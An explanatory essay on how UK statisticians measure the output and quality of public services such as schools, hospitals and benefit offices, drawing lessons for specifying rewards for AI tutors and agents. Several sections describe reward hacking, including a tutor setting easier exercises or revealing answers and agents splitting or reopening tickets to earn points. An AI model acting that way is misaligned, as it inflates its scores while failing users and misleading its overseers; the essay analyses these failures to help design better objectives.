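# What hard-to-measure public services teach about specifying AI objectives

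## What is the output of a service that has no price?

A non-market service is supplied free or nearly free, so no market price shows what it is worth to its users. State schooling, public hospital care and the handling of benefit claims are the large examples. Statisticians have had to define what such services produce, and health economists and education researchers have tried to measure the quality of that output. Developers building artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the same sectors now need their own definitions, because they train a system to improve a score and someone has to decide what the score counts.

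For gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures the output of schools in England by pupil attendance. It multiplies the number of pupils enrolled by the attendance rate, then weights the result by the cost per pupil in that kind of school. A year in a special school counts for more because it costs more. A secondary school with 1,000 pupils and 92% attendance produces 920 pupil-years of education. If attendance rises to 94% the next year, its output grows by about 2.2%, regardless of how much the pupils learn.

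Now suppose the school also runs an AI tutor, a chatbot that sets mathematics exercises and explains mistakes, and the head teacher wants to know what the tutor produced. She could use its logs to measure exercises completed, hours of conversation, the share of answers that were right, or the share of sessions that pupils rated highly. None of these is obviously the tutor's output, but the developer still has to pick one, or a mixture, and training will then shape the tutor to raise it.

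### Why a price settles the matter for a haircut

If a barber's takings rise from £100,000 to £110,000 in a year while the price of a haircut rises from £20 to £22, he has given 5,000 haircuts in both years and his output has not grown. National accountants generally measure market output this way, dividing the value of sales by a price index. This is the standard method in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for measuring economies, and the United Nations kept it in the draft of the 2025 edition.

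A price also carries information about worth. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) sets out the reasoning. If a rival can do the job more cheaply, or will accept a thinner margin, the rival bids the price down. A customer who expects to get more out of the product bids it up. Where the two pressures balance,

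sum of costs = market price = discounted sum of expected benefits,

where the costs include a normal margin for the producer and "discounted" means that benefits further in the future count for less. The equation depends on real competition, which many markets lack. It also concerns the benefits that the buyer *expects* at the moment of purchase. For a haircut this hardly matters, since there is a mirror. For a lesson it matters a good deal: the fee that parents pay a private tutor reflects what they hope the child will learn, and they may never find out how much of it the tutor was responsible for. Even a subscription price for an AI tutor would be weak evidence of learning.

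A lesson in a state school has no price, and it is not clear what unit a price would apply to. Hill (1977), in *On Goods and Services*, insisted that the search for units in which to count services is not an idle metaphysical pursuit, because there can be no prices without units of quantity. A haircut is an obvious unit, but the unit of teaching might be an hour of lessons, a pupil taught for a year, or a topic understood. Triplett (2009), in *Output and Productivity Measures for Medical Care and Education*, quotes the economist Zvi Griliches as saying of services in general that "it is not exactly clear what is being transacted". Triplett counted medical care and education among the hard cases, and saw far less progress on education than on medical care.

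### Input, activity, output, outcome

The 2008 SNA deals with the question by distinguishing inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, which people tend to lump together as "results". Its example, reprinted in the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services*, is health care. The inputs are staff labour, drugs, electricity, and wear on buildings and equipment. The activities are what staff do with these, such as examining a patient or operating on a heart. The output is the service the patient receives. The outcome is the patient's health afterwards, which also depends on other factors, such as whether the patient gives up smoking.

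The same chain fits the other services, and an AI tutor too.

| Service | Input | Activity | Output | Outcome | What else moves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Staff time, drugs, equipment | Examinations, operations | Care the patient receives | The patient's health | Smoking, diet, housing |
| School | Teachers' time, buildings | Lessons given, work marked | Teaching the pupil receives | What the pupil knows and can do | The pupil's effort, family |
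| Benefit office | Caseworkers' time, computers | Forms checked, interviews held | A claim handled | The claimant's living standard | Wages, rents, family help |
| AI tutor | Computing time, licences | Messages sent, exercises set | Tuition the pupil receives | What the pupil knows and can do | All of the school's factors, and the school |

The entry for the benefit office leaves out the money claimants want because the service is the administration of their claims. *How to Measure Government Productivity*, a 2006 review article by ab Iorwerth, an economist at Canada's finance ministry, explains that national accountants treat the payment itself as a transfer, which appears as household income, so an office that pays out twice as much does not necessarily produce twice as much.

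The SNA gives two warnings about the chain. The first is against stopping at inputs or activities. Statisticians may have to count activities when they have nothing better, but they should measure the service provided to the user, and an activity is only a step towards that. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, gives an example in its handbook on prices and volumes. If a new treatment makes some operations unnecessary, the count of operations falls, and the hospital appears to produce less even though its patients are better off.

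The other warning is not to treat the outcome as the output. Sanitation, housing, nutrition, tobacco, alcohol and pollution all affect a population's health, and their combined effect may far exceed that of the health service, so a rise in life expectancy is not simply the hospitals' output. Similarly, what people in a community know depends on how hard they study and on their attitudes and motivation, as well as on teaching. If pupils' marks rise in the year the school buys the AI tutor, but the school also has a new head of mathematics, a revised syllabus and anxious parents, the tutor may account for only part of the rise.

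Statisticians must therefore measure something between what staff do and what happens to the user, a fairly narrow range with unclear boundaries. Eurostat's handbook lists the amount of teaching a pupil receives as a measure of output, but for ab Iorwerth, a count of hours taught may be closer to an input. Measures of output can also take account of outcomes, because the SNA allows statisticians to adjust a count of output for quality by looking at the service's effect on outcomes. The economist Tony Atkinson, who reviewed the UK's methods in 2005, would include only the part of an outcome that the service itself caused.

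### When output equals cost by definition

For most of the history of national accounting, statisticians avoided measuring the output of public services directly. The founders of the discipline disagreed about how to treat these services. According to the UK Statistics Authority, Simon Kuznets proposed leaving them out of the accounts, and John Hicks changed his mind at least twice. Statisticians eventually settled on the inputs-equal-outputs convention, which sets a service's output equal to the cost of its inputs. They could use it because governments know what they spend. There were no sales figures to work from, and, as ab Iorwerth explains, accountants thought the difficulties of measuring output directly were insurmountable.

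Under this convention, measured productivity can never change. Let *I* be the volume of inputs (staff, supplies and equipment, adjusted for price changes) and *O* the volume of output. Productivity is *O*/*I*. The convention sets *O* = *I*, so productivity is 1 every year and its growth is zero, whatever happens in the wards and classrooms. Adding a profit margin does not help. If accountants assume that output is worth 2% more than cost, productivity becomes 1.02 only because of that assumption.

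The convention can also get the direction of change wrong. In an example from ab Iorwerth, an office buys a machine to write cheques and lets its clerks go. Wages fall by more than the machine costs, so total input falls and the accounts record a fall in output, even though the office sends out the same number of cheques, perhaps with fewer mistakes. The accounts would record a fall in the same way if an office replaced caseworkers with a cheaper AI agent.

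Inputs would measure a public service's output exactly if its technology never changed and doubling its inputs always doubled its output. That is hard to believe of medicine. For defence, a better measure is hard to find because nobody has agreed on a unit of output, and the SNA still permits an input-based method there.

Public services account for about a fifth of UK GDP, more than twice the share of manufacturing, so an error of one percentage point in the growth of public service output moves measured growth of the whole UK economy by about 0.2 points. In most of the other G7 economies the share is between 19% and 24%, and in the United States it is about 14%. During the pandemic, the UK, which by then measured most of these services directly, reported a larger fall in GDP than countries that relied on the convention of counting inputs. This is largely because a count of teaching received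 drops when schools close, while a count of inputs barely moves if teachers stay on the payroll.

The 1993 edition of the SNA recommended direct measurement, and the ONS began to introduce it around 1998. Direct measurement gives different results from the convention in ordinary years too. In 2024, according to the ONS, the inputs of UK public services grew by 3.0%, their output by 3.5% and their productivity by 0.4%. Under the convention, output would have grown by 3.0% and productivity would not have changed. In June 2023 the UK's productivity statistics still set the output of social security administration equal to its inputs, according to the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review. By spring 2025 the ONS had an activity-based measure for that service, but defence and policing were still measured by the convention.

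### The number an AI system is trained on

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as looking up a record, asking a question or filling in a form. Developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a course of action, a procedure gives the result a numerical score called the reward signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A success criterion plays a similar role after training. It is the test a customer uses to judge or pay the agent, or the firm that runs it, such as the share of claims closed within a day.

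*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of the number. In some cases people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. In others, another AI model judges the answers, or a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known solution. The number is always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the developers' real aim. Let *r\** be the true worth of an answer and *r̃* the reward it receives. The training algorithm has access only to *r̃*, so it cannot detect the gap *r\** − *r̃*. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the model towards behaviour that scores high on *r̃* while *r\** gets worse.

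Suppose the school's AI tutor is rewarded for the share of exercises that pupils answer correctly. Good teaching raises that share, but so do easier exercises and hints that give away the answer. The reward is the same for all three, so training does not favour good teaching, which is probably the hardest of them to learn. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to this kind of compression, in which a single score covers many different behaviours, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn equal marks. The ONS's figure for the school is compressed in the same way, because it counts 920 pupil-years whether the pupils spent them on algebra or on films.

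Social scientists described versions of this problem long before language models existed. Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Both laws allow that a proxy can be useful at first. Wang and colleagues note that high reward does tend to go with real quality early in training, but that it stops being a reliable sign of quality under strong optimisation, which pushes the model towards unusual answers of a kind the evaluator has seldom encountered.

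### Describing a service and rewarding it

When a statistic that describes a service is used as a reward, it changes the behaviour of whoever earns the reward. As a statistic, the inputs-equal-outputs convention was uninformative about productivity for decades, but there is little reason to think it changed how any nurse or teacher worked. If the same definition were used as a reward, a hospital would earn more by spending more, and an AI tutor would score higher by using more computing time.

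Atkinson, as ab Iorwerth reports, advised keeping measures of output separate from indicators used to reward performance. In ab Iorwerth's example, if officials judge schools by the number of pupils who pass exams, the exams may become easier, and a rising pass rate then no longer shows that pupils have learned more. A performance indicator should be simple and precise and can change from year to year, whereas a series for the national accounts can go through complicated transformations but has to be consistent over time. A reward for an AI system must also stay accurate while an algorithm searches for the easiest way to raise it.

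Statistical measures of a service's output are hard to keep apart from the measures used to manage it, because statisticians mostly use data that administrators already collect for management. In the UK's public service productivity figures, which are separate from GDP, an adjustment for the quality of education raised measured output by 25% between 1997 and 2019. The UK Statistics Authority concedes that the adjustment relied mainly on performance metrics that government policy directly influences, during a period of active debate about grade inflation. Some of that 25% may reflect better schooling, but exam results alone cannot show how much.

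A measure can therefore work well for compiling statistics and still fail as a reward, once a person benefits from raising it or a training algorithm optimizes it. Most questions about using such measures for AI agents depend on this difference.

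## Why do counts of activity mislead?

The UK's first direct measures of public services raised doubts even before anyone's pay depended on them. From about 1998 the ONS measured roughly two-thirds of public services, by value, by counting activities such as operations carried out, pupils taught and benefit claims handled. The estimated productivity of these services had risen fairly steadily until 1997, but it fell by more than 20% over the next four or five years. The UK Statistics Authority recalls that the fall was hard to understand and that no other evidence supported it. The same counts were also used to calculate GDP, so users began to doubt the GDP figures too.

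Measured productivity falls whenever inputs grow faster than the count of activities, even if the service improves. Suppose a hospital hires more nurses and its patients suffer fewer complications, but its surgeons perform the same number of operations. The hospital's measured productivity falls, so the extra nurses look like waste.

At the end of 2003 Len Cook, then the National Statistician, asked Tony Atkinson to review the methods. Atkinson (2005), in *The Atkinson review*, defended direct measurement and found the fault in the way the ONS had carried it out. His starting point was that national accounts should record value. An operation has value only so far as the patient ends up better off than without it, so a tally of operations is not enough. He set out nine principles, which the UK Statistics Authority still treats as binding:

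- A: measure non-market output, as far as possible, in the same way as market output.
- B: adjust output for quality, counting only the service's own contribution to the outcome.
- C: allow for public services becoming more valuable as the economy grows.
- D: before measuring another service directly, check that the measure covers the whole service, allows for quality and implies believable productivity figures, and review it regularly afterwards.
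- E: cover the whole United Kingdom.
- F: measure inputs comprehensively, including the use of buildings and equipment.
- G: use price indices for pay and purchases that are detailed enough to follow changes in the mix of inputs.
- H: look for independent evidence on productivity, since a single number has limits.
- I: state the margins of error.

Principles D and H respond most directly to the unexplained fall. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (Patterson, 2009) reports that, by 2009, improvements in counting had added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005, even though the services provided in those years had not changed.

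### The cost-weighted activity index

To add a knee replacement to a blood test, statisticians have to decide how much each one counts. For market services they would use prices. For public services the ONS uses cost weights, the average cost of one unit of each activity, and combines them in a cost-weighted activity index:

*L*₁ = *L*₀ × (Σ *c*₀*q*₁) / (Σ *c*₀*q*₀)

Here *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the index values for last year and this year, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quantities of an activity in those years, *c*₀ is its unit cost last year, and Σ sums over all activities. Both sums use last year's costs, so a general pay rise is not counted as extra output.

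The argument for weighting services by cost is that a government would not knowingly spend more on a service than it thinks the service is worth, so cost is a lower bound on value. Atkinson's own reason was that he thought nothing else was feasible yet. Twenty years later, the UK Statistics Authority still described cost weights as "not a strong metric", but kept them for most services because it had no practical alternative.

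Counts of activity mislead when a service finds a cheaper way to do the same thing. For example, suppose a hospital replaces 100 knees a year. An inpatient operation, with at least one night in hospital, costs £6,000 and a day case costs £3,000 (the figures are invented). In the first year, 80 patients stay overnight and 20 go home the same day. In the second year, 20 stay overnight and 80 go home the same day.

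| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient operations | 80 | 20 |
| Day cases | 20 | 80 |
| Knees replaced | 100 | 100 |
| Output with separate weights (£6,000 and £3,000) | £540,000 | £360,000 |
| Output with one weight (£5,400) | £540,000 | £540,000 |

With separate weights, the output index falls from 100 to 66.7, although 100 people get new knees in both years. If the hospital's costs also fall by a third, its measured productivity doesn't change, so the statistics don't show the improvement.

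If the hospital made each inpatient operation cheaper, its inputs would fall, its output would stay the same, and its productivity on the index would rise. But it gets no credit for moving patients to a cheaper activity, even though health services work hard to achieve that kind of saving.

The ONS's remedy, due in its statistics from spring 2025, is to give equivalent treatments equal weights. The UK Statistics Authority explains that the ONS adds up the spending on a group of clinically similar treatments and divides it by the number of patients. In the example, every knee treatment gets a weight of £540,000 / 100 = £5,400, however long the patient stays. Output is then the same in both years while inputs fall by a third, so productivity rises by 50%.

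The ONS made the same change for ambulance services. Telephone advice costs less than a paramedic's visit, which costs less than a journey to hospital, so when these activities were weighted by cost, a service that spared people unnecessary journeys appeared to produce less. All three now get the same average weight. The ONS left emergency calls out of the average because they are not really an alternative to an ambulance journey. It also worked out a correction for people who go to an emergency department when a family doctor would have been enough, but shelved it because the effect on total output was tiny.

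Someone has to judge which treatments are equivalent, and may judge wrongly. If surgeons keep patients with difficult knee operations in hospital overnight and send the easy cases home, giving both groups the same weight gives too much credit for the easy cases. The UK Statistics Authority's example avoids this by specifying operations of the same complexity. Counting equivalent treatments as different also causes errors. *New Medical Treatments, Quality Improvements and Public Health Measures* (Weale, 2024) describes how specialist centres in the United States once replaced an old cataract treatment with a much cheaper one, and the national accounts did not record the saving.

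### What counts as one unit

Weights don't help if the units are wrong. Until the 2018–19 financial year, the cost data for English hospitals listed "excess bed days", the days a patient stays in hospital beyond the expected period, as a separate activity. A patient who caught an infection and stayed an extra week therefore added to the hospital's measured output. The ONS has decided to remove these days from its figures for earlier years, back to 2014–15.

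The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts hospital care in "finished consultant episodes", and a new episode begins whenever a patient moves from one consultant to another. Two hospitals can therefore treat the same patient equally well but record different amounts of output because one transfers the patient between consultants more often. Researchers at the University of York, who compile a rival measure, count the whole hospital stay as one unit, so these transfers don't affect the total. The UK Statistics Authority recommended that the ONS look into switching to this method, which would require processing individual patient records.

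The measure for benefit offices failed because of the opposite problem, many units turning into one. The ONS used to count the case files that officials processed or kept open. Then the government began to replace six benefits with a single one, Universal Credit, partly to remove duplicated work. A household that had needed several files now needed one. According to the UK Statistics Authority, if every file cost the same and inputs stayed constant, productivity would have appeared to fall by up to 86%. The Authority doesn't show how it calculated this figure. Going from six files to one is a fall of 83% (1 − 1/6), while a fall of 86% would require seven files (1 − 1/7). For a household that had claimed only two of the old benefits, the fall would be 50%. A fall of any size would have been the wrong result, and in 2018 the ONS withdrew the measure and went back to setting output equal to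 inputs.

Weighting claims by cost could not fix the count. If a Universal Credit claim is cheaper to handle than the claims it replaces, it gets a lower weight, so measured output falls along with inputs and the saving doesn't show up, just as with the knees. The UK Statistics Authority's chapter on social security describes another problem. Officials moved the simplest claims to Universal Credit first and the harder ones later, so the average claim changed from one year to the next.

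The new measure keeps the formula above but replaces the unit cost *c* with *b*, a benefit's average payment. If a household used to receive £900 a month through three old benefits and now receives £900 through Universal Credit, it contributes the same output before and after, so any saving in administration appears as higher productivity. A separate adjustment accounts for the growing number of entitlements inside each Universal Credit claim. Benefits outside the merger keep their cost weights.

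This fixes the worst fault but introduces a new assumption, that handling a claim is worth more when the claim pays more. The assumption is harmless when comparing two ways of paying the same household. It would be a poor guide for a caseworker choosing whose claim to open first, since a small payment may be more urgent than a large one.

### Prevention and avoided cost

Prevention is even harder to capture in an activity index, because successful prevention reduces the activity being counted. If statisticians measure a fire service by the fires it puts out, better fire prevention lowers its measured output. Patterson reports that Atkinson proposed weighting the service's work by what fires cost the community instead of what responding costs the fire service. That might improve the comparison between a warehouse fire and a rubbish bin fire, but on its own it gives no credit for preventing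 fires.

Firefighters in England attended 31% fewer fires in 2017–18 than in 2009–10. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that the output of UK fire services fell by 10% between 2009 and 2016 while their inputs fell by 18%, so productivity rose by about 9%. The output measure included some prevention work, but only as hours spent on inspections, home visits and campaigns. If that work reduced the number of fires, the services' success was recorded as a fall in output. But smoke alarms had also become common, furniture had become less flammable and the law on smoking had changed. The ONS concluded that trends alone could not show how much of the reduction was due to the fire services.

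For such cases the UK Statistics Authority proposes to replace the cost of a preventive service with the cost it avoids:

value of preventive service A = (reduction in the probability of needing service B) × (discounted cost of service B)

A cheap course that keeps people out of an expensive operation then gets a weight that reflects the operation.

Weale worked through the data for England's Diabetes Prevention Programme, which offers classes on diet, weight and exercise to people whose blood sugar is high but not yet diabetic. A study of matched patients found that after three years 127 of every 1,000 people referred to the programme had diabetes, against 154 of every 1,000 comparable people who were not referred. That is 27 cases prevented or delayed. Weale put the cost of treating a case at £1,000 a year for 20 years, or £14,600 after discounting, so the saving per 1,000 referrals is

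27 × £14,600 = £394,200.

The patients also gain health. Weale measured this in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of life counts for more the healthier it is. He assumed half a QALY per case after discounting, at £60,000 per QALY:

27 × 0.5 × £60,000 = £810,000.

The programme cost about £159,000 per 1,000 referrals, so the weight for one person referred is £159 if statisticians use cost. It is £394 if they use the avoided-cost formula and £1,204 if they also include the health gain. The avoided-cost formula is a clear improvement on cost, but it still leaves out two-thirds of the benefit. The UK Statistics Authority accepted this omission for now because many things besides health services change people's health.

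Weale worked out the price at which the programme would have been only just worth having, £1,204 per referral, and treated the programme as if it had been available at that price the year before it started. He did this instead of simply adding £1.2 million to the output of the health service. When the programme starts, the price drops to £159. The logarithm of 159/1,204 is about −2.02, and the accounts record a fall of that size in the price of this service, weighted by its share of health spending. For given spending, lower prices mean a higher volume of output. But 100,000 referrals account for only £15.9 million of the £151.6 billion spent on health, so total health output rises by about 0.02% in the first year and hardly at all after that, even though the programme is worth more than seven times its cost.

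The diabetes programme is also unusually easy to evaluate, because it has a list of participants and the disease has a clear diagnosis. But the main study was not a randomised trial, trials abroad had found larger effects, and Weale chose the delay before the health gain for lack of better guidance. To use the formula more widely, the ONS would have to pair each preventive service with the service it prevents, know what the prevented service costs, and have sound evidence that the first reduces use of the second. It would also need to check whether the probabilities hold from year to year. The UK Statistics Authority wants the pairings fixed before any calculation, so that nobody can choose them to get a particular result. It also worried that money might move to diabetes prevention simply because other kinds of prevention did not get the same generous treatment. By March 2025 the ONS had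 not yet applied the method to health care.

Prevention is likely to lower measured output most where a service can meet all the demand it faces. Gaughan (2023), in *Measuring productivity and the impact of prevention*, points out that English hospitals have long waiting lists, so if one person no longer needs a bed, somebody else gets it sooner and the number of patients treated stays about the same. He describes the pandemic as a rare exception. Hospitals cancelled planned operations to prevent infection, and the York measure of health service productivity was more than 24% lower in 2020/21 than the year before. The measure did not count the infections avoided.

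Misleading counts of activity matter more when they are tied to targets. The UK's benefits department has a savings target (£1.7 billion in 2024–25), which it pursues largely by finding and correcting wrong payments. The UK Statistics Authority warns that this can create perverse incentives. Getting a payment right from the start adds nothing to the savings from corrections.

### Should the accounts adjust for quality at all?

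Even with sensible units and weights, a botched knee replacement counts as much as a good one. The natural fix is to multiply the count by a factor for quality, as Atkinson's principle B requires. The two rulebooks for national accounts conflict on this. The 2008 System of National Accounts recommends that measures of output "fully reflect changes in both quantity and quality", but the European System of Accounts 2010, which binds EU members and was also followed by the UK, excludes such adjustments from the main accounts.

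The European text accepts that quality matters and gives two tests for whether two units of a service are equivalent. They can be equivalent because they cost the same, on the theory that citizens would not agree to pay different amounts for the same thing, or because they produce the same outcome. The knee replacements are different products under the cost test and the same product under the outcome test. The text says that the outcome test often seems more relevant, but that using it requires agreement on objectives, such as whether it is better to give a patient one more year in good health or two in bad health. Countries would answer differently, so their figures would no longer be comparable.

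There was also a budgetary motive. Member states pay into the EU budget in proportion to national income, so the law governs how that income is calculated, as the UK Statistics Authority explains. This motive is limited, though, because contributions depend on income at current prices, and a quality adjustment changes only the volume of output.

The UK Statistics Authority cites an argument against the exclusion that Foxton and colleagues made in 2019, which is that applying the same weak method everywhere does not make the results comparable. The method understates output in a country whose hospitals are improving and overstates it in one whose hospitals are getting worse, so a comparison between the two is wrong by the sum of the errors. This argument seems right, but it assumes that the adjustments are sound, and the UK's adjustment for schools, which relies on exam results, shows that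 they may not be.

Governments might favour quality adjustments for making public services look more productive, but the UK's adjustments have moved the figures in both directions. The adjustment for courts and prisons, which covers escapes, assaults, self-harm, reoffending and delays, has been consistently negative since 2010. Overall, though, the new methods raise the figures. Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, estimates that with them UK GDP growth could have been 0.1 percentage points a year higher since 1997. Heys is not a neutral source, since he also co-wrote the paper proposing that the UK adopt quality adjustment in its national accounts.

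Before 2010, the UK's GDP included a crude quality adjustment for schools, a fixed addition of a quarter of one per cent a year. Since then, the UK has used quality adjustments only in its separate productivity statistics. In July 2023 the National Statistician agreed to bring them into the national accounts, and the UK plans to do so as it moves to the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, possibly in stages and depending on funding.

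### Counting lessons during the pandemic

The pandemic weakened the claim that uniform rules make countries' figures comparable. The UK's GDP fell further than that of countries that counted inputs, and none of the difference came from quality adjustment, which the European rules already excluded. According to the UK Statistics Authority, those rules required direct measurement only in annual figures, and many European countries still used inputs for quarterly GDP.

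The UK's direct count had difficulties of its own. When schools closed in March 2020, most pupils moved online, and the ONS had to decide how much a pupil at home should count. To count each as a full pupil would ignore what the closures had taken away. To count each as zero would ignore the teaching that continued. The Office for National Statistics surveyed teachers through a smartphone app and used the formula

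weight of a remote pupil = (share of normal teaching provided) × (1 − share of instruction that depended on parents).

The second factor excludes teaching by parents, because households produce it, not schools. In April 2020 primary teachers worked 71% of their normal hours and estimated that parents did 40% of the teaching, so a remote primary pupil counted as 0.71 × 0.60, or about 0.43, of a pupil in class. A remote secondary pupil counted as 0.68.

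The method stopped working in September, after schools reopened. Some teachers were now teaching a full classroom and a few isolated pupils at home, and working longer hours than before the pandemic, so their hours no longer indicated what a child at home received. The ONS instead estimated how much of the classroom content the materials for remote pupils covered. For primary schools, the share was about 55% in December and rose to about 85% in January 2021, when schools closed again.

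The figure rose because it was a ratio of remote to classroom teaching, and the classroom was covering less. Schools had started to use the remote materials for the few children who still came in. Remote teaching had not suddenly become that much better, and nobody had tried to raise the figure. The ONS changed the question again and asked teachers to compare with a normal year.

When the ONS revised its spring 2020 estimates to the same basis as the autumn's, it cut the weight given to a remote primary pupil from 43–58% to 29–40%. This new judgement about how much a primary school lesson at home should count increased the estimated fall in education output in the second quarter of 2020 from 23.1% to 36.7%, and the estimated fall in the UK's GDP from 19.0% to 19.5%. Counting inputs would have avoided the judgement, but would have recorded almost nothing of what happened to the pupils.

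### Agents scored on tickets, messages or cases

Activity counts are tempting because the data are already available. The ONS has measured its own productivity as the number of statistical bulletins and articles it publishes per member of staff, without adjusting for accuracy, although the UK Statistics Authority suggests adjusting for major errors. For an AI agent, the available counts are tickets closed, messages sent and cases processed. A score built on them is an activity index, typically cruder than the ONS's because it gives every unit the same weight.

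An agent that answers claimants' questions for a benefit office might earn a point for each ticket it closes. If half of the questions come from one badly worded letter, the agent would lose half of its future points by getting the letter rewritten, unless a backlog of other questions took their place. It would also lose three points each time it settled in one conversation what used to take four tickets. Similarly, an AI tutor scored on messages sent would lose points whenever a pupil understood the first explanation.

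In a national statistic, these errors misdescribe the service and statisticians can correct them years later, but in training they change what the agent does. An agent might sometimes split one claim into two, pass a case to another agent and take it back, or close a ticket that the claimant then has to reopen. Each of these actions earns extra points, so training would make it more common even if neither the agent nor anyone else planned it. Excess bed days and consultant episodes are the same kind of loophole, and they remained in the hospital figures for years.

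Some of the statisticians' fixes apply fairly directly to AI agents. A developer can count a claimant's whole problem, from first contact to final settlement, as York counts a whole hospital stay. They can also give equal credit for equivalent results, whether the agent reached them through one short message or a long exchange, and deduct the cost of computing and staff time. The agent would then gain nothing by splitting cases or taking the expensive route.

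Prevention is harder to measure, because tickets stop arriving when an agent prevents problems, but also when it is so unhelpful that people give up or when the contact form becomes hard to find. The avoided-cost method can handle this only because it relies on causal evidence and on pairings fixed in advance. Rewarding an agent for avoided contacts would likewise require a comparison group of claimants who did not deal with it, and a check on whether the people who stopped writing had received their money.

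## How is the quality of health care measured, and do medical AI rewards measure the same thing?

Statisticians need a measure of patients' health to tell a good knee replacement from a botched one. Health economists at the University of York calculate the quality adjustment for English hospitals and base it on the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

### From a patient's health to a hospital's output

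Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A few health states score below 0. *Accounting for the Quality of NHS Output* (Bojke, Castelli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who needs an urgent heart operation. Without it, she will live one more year at a score of 0.4, or 0.4 QALYs. With it, she will live five years at 0.6, or 3 QALYs, so the operation produces 2.6 QALYs.

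The sum of these gains over all patients would be a good measure of what the National Health Service (NHS) produces. Nobody can calculate it, because hospitals do not routinely ask patients how healthy they are before and after treatment, and nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Bojke and colleagues think the national accounts don't need data on untreated outcomes, because the accounts measure growth. If untreated patients would do as badly this year as last, a change in the health of treated patients is enough to show whether care improved. Comparing heart surgery with knee surgery, however, does require knowing how patients would have fared without treatment.

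York therefore pieces the QALY together from data that already exist. For each type of hospital treatment, the factor that takes last year (0) to this year (1) is

quality factor = [(*a*₁ − *k*) / (*a*₀ − *k*)] × (*T*₁ / *T*₀)

*T* = (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r* − (e^(*sw*) − 1) / *s*

where

- *a* is the share of patients still alive 30 days after admission,
- *k* is patients' average health before treatment divided by their average health after it,
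- *L* is their remaining life expectancy in years,
- *w* is the waiting time in years, taken at the point that 80% of patients do not exceed,
- *r* and *s* are the discount rates for future life and for waiting.

The term *a* − *k* represents the health gain. If survivors' health rises from *h*₀ to *h*\* and the dead count as zero, the average gain is *ah*\* − *h*₀, which equals *h*\*(*a* − *k*). *T* is the time over which patients enjoy the gain. Its first part is remaining life, with distant years counting for less. Its second part subtracts the wait, and each extra week subtracts slightly more than the one before.

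In this example, patients who undergo a planned operation have 15 years to live, *k* is 0.8, and both discount rates are 1.5%. All the figures except *k* are invented.

| | Last year | This year | Effect on measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after 30 days | 98.0% | 98.5% | +2.8% |
| Waiting time | 26 weeks | 13 weeks | +1.9% |
| Remaining life | 15 years | 15 years | none |

The survival effect is 0.185 / 0.180 = 1.028, and the waiting effect is 13.18 / 12.93 = 1.019. Their product is 1.048, so 100 operations this year count as about 105 of last year's.

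The weak point is *k*, because York assumes its value for most patients. When Bojke and colleagues wrote, the NHS sent health questionnaires before and after treatment only to patients having hip replacements, knee replacements, hernia repairs or varicose vein removal, who made up less than 2% of all hospital patients. For everybody else, York fixes *k* at 0.8 for planned admissions and 0.4 for emergencies. The factor for these patients therefore depends on whether they survived, how long people like them tend to live and, for planned treatment, how long they waited. It would not change if surgeons found a way to leave survivors in much better health.

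The assumed value of *k* also affects how much a saved life counts. The half-point rise in survival adds 2.8% to output if *k* is 0.8, but 0.9% if it is 0.4. The York researchers looked for better data and considered a collection of over 30,000 health questionnaires, largely from patients treated in Cardiff. But few people had answered more than once, and those who had were often being treated for something else the second time.

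Life expectancy causes a different problem because York takes it from national life tables, using the patients' age and sex, so it rises when a hospital treats younger people or when the whole population lives longer. Arabadzhyan, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *Productivity of the English National Health Service 2022/23*, found that the quality adjustment raised that year's growth in NHS output from 2.32% to 2.39%. Most of the increase came from life expectancy, the component over which hospitals have the least control, and a little came from shorter waits, while survival and the patients' own reports lowered the figure.

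### Waiting times and satisfaction

In the example, halving a six-month wait adds less to output than half a percentage point of survival, though it would be a great improvement for anyone on the list. Cutting the wait by a fortnight would add about 0.3%. The UK Statistics Authority calls the effect of waiting times "trivial" and explains that the method treats a wait as a delay before the patient starts to benefit, then spreads that delay over the rest of the patient's life. The method ignores the possibility that people get worse while they wait. The Authority found evidence that delay raises the risk of death for some treatments, but no rule general enough to build into the statistics.

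Patients also care about being treated with respect, which survival rates don't measure. The ONS therefore adjusts separately for patients' experience. It uses surveys that the Care Quality Commission, England's health care regulator, runs among hospital inpatients, emergency patients and users of mental health services. The ONS has now added a national survey of general practice patients.

It left out the Friends and Family Test, a feedback form that many NHS services use. NHS England itself advised against using the test. Filling in the form is voluntary, so those who do are probably not typical, and nobody knows in which direction they differ. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer has the same problem.

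General practice needed another approach, because few visits to a family doctor end in death or surgery. For patients with heart disease, a past stroke or high blood pressure, York counts a consultation as 30% more valuable if the recorded blood pressure is at or below 150/90. The blood pressure readings come from a scheme that also pays practices for reaching that target.

### Objections to the QALY

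Most objections to the QALY concern its use in deciding which patients to treat. Suppose two people need the same drug to survive, and each would live ten more years with it. One has a permanent disability that lowers her quality-of-life score to 0.7. Saving her yields 7 QALYs and saving the other person yields 10, so a health service that maximises QALYs saves the other person first. Critics call this discrimination, because she is already worse off and now also gets lower priority for the drug.

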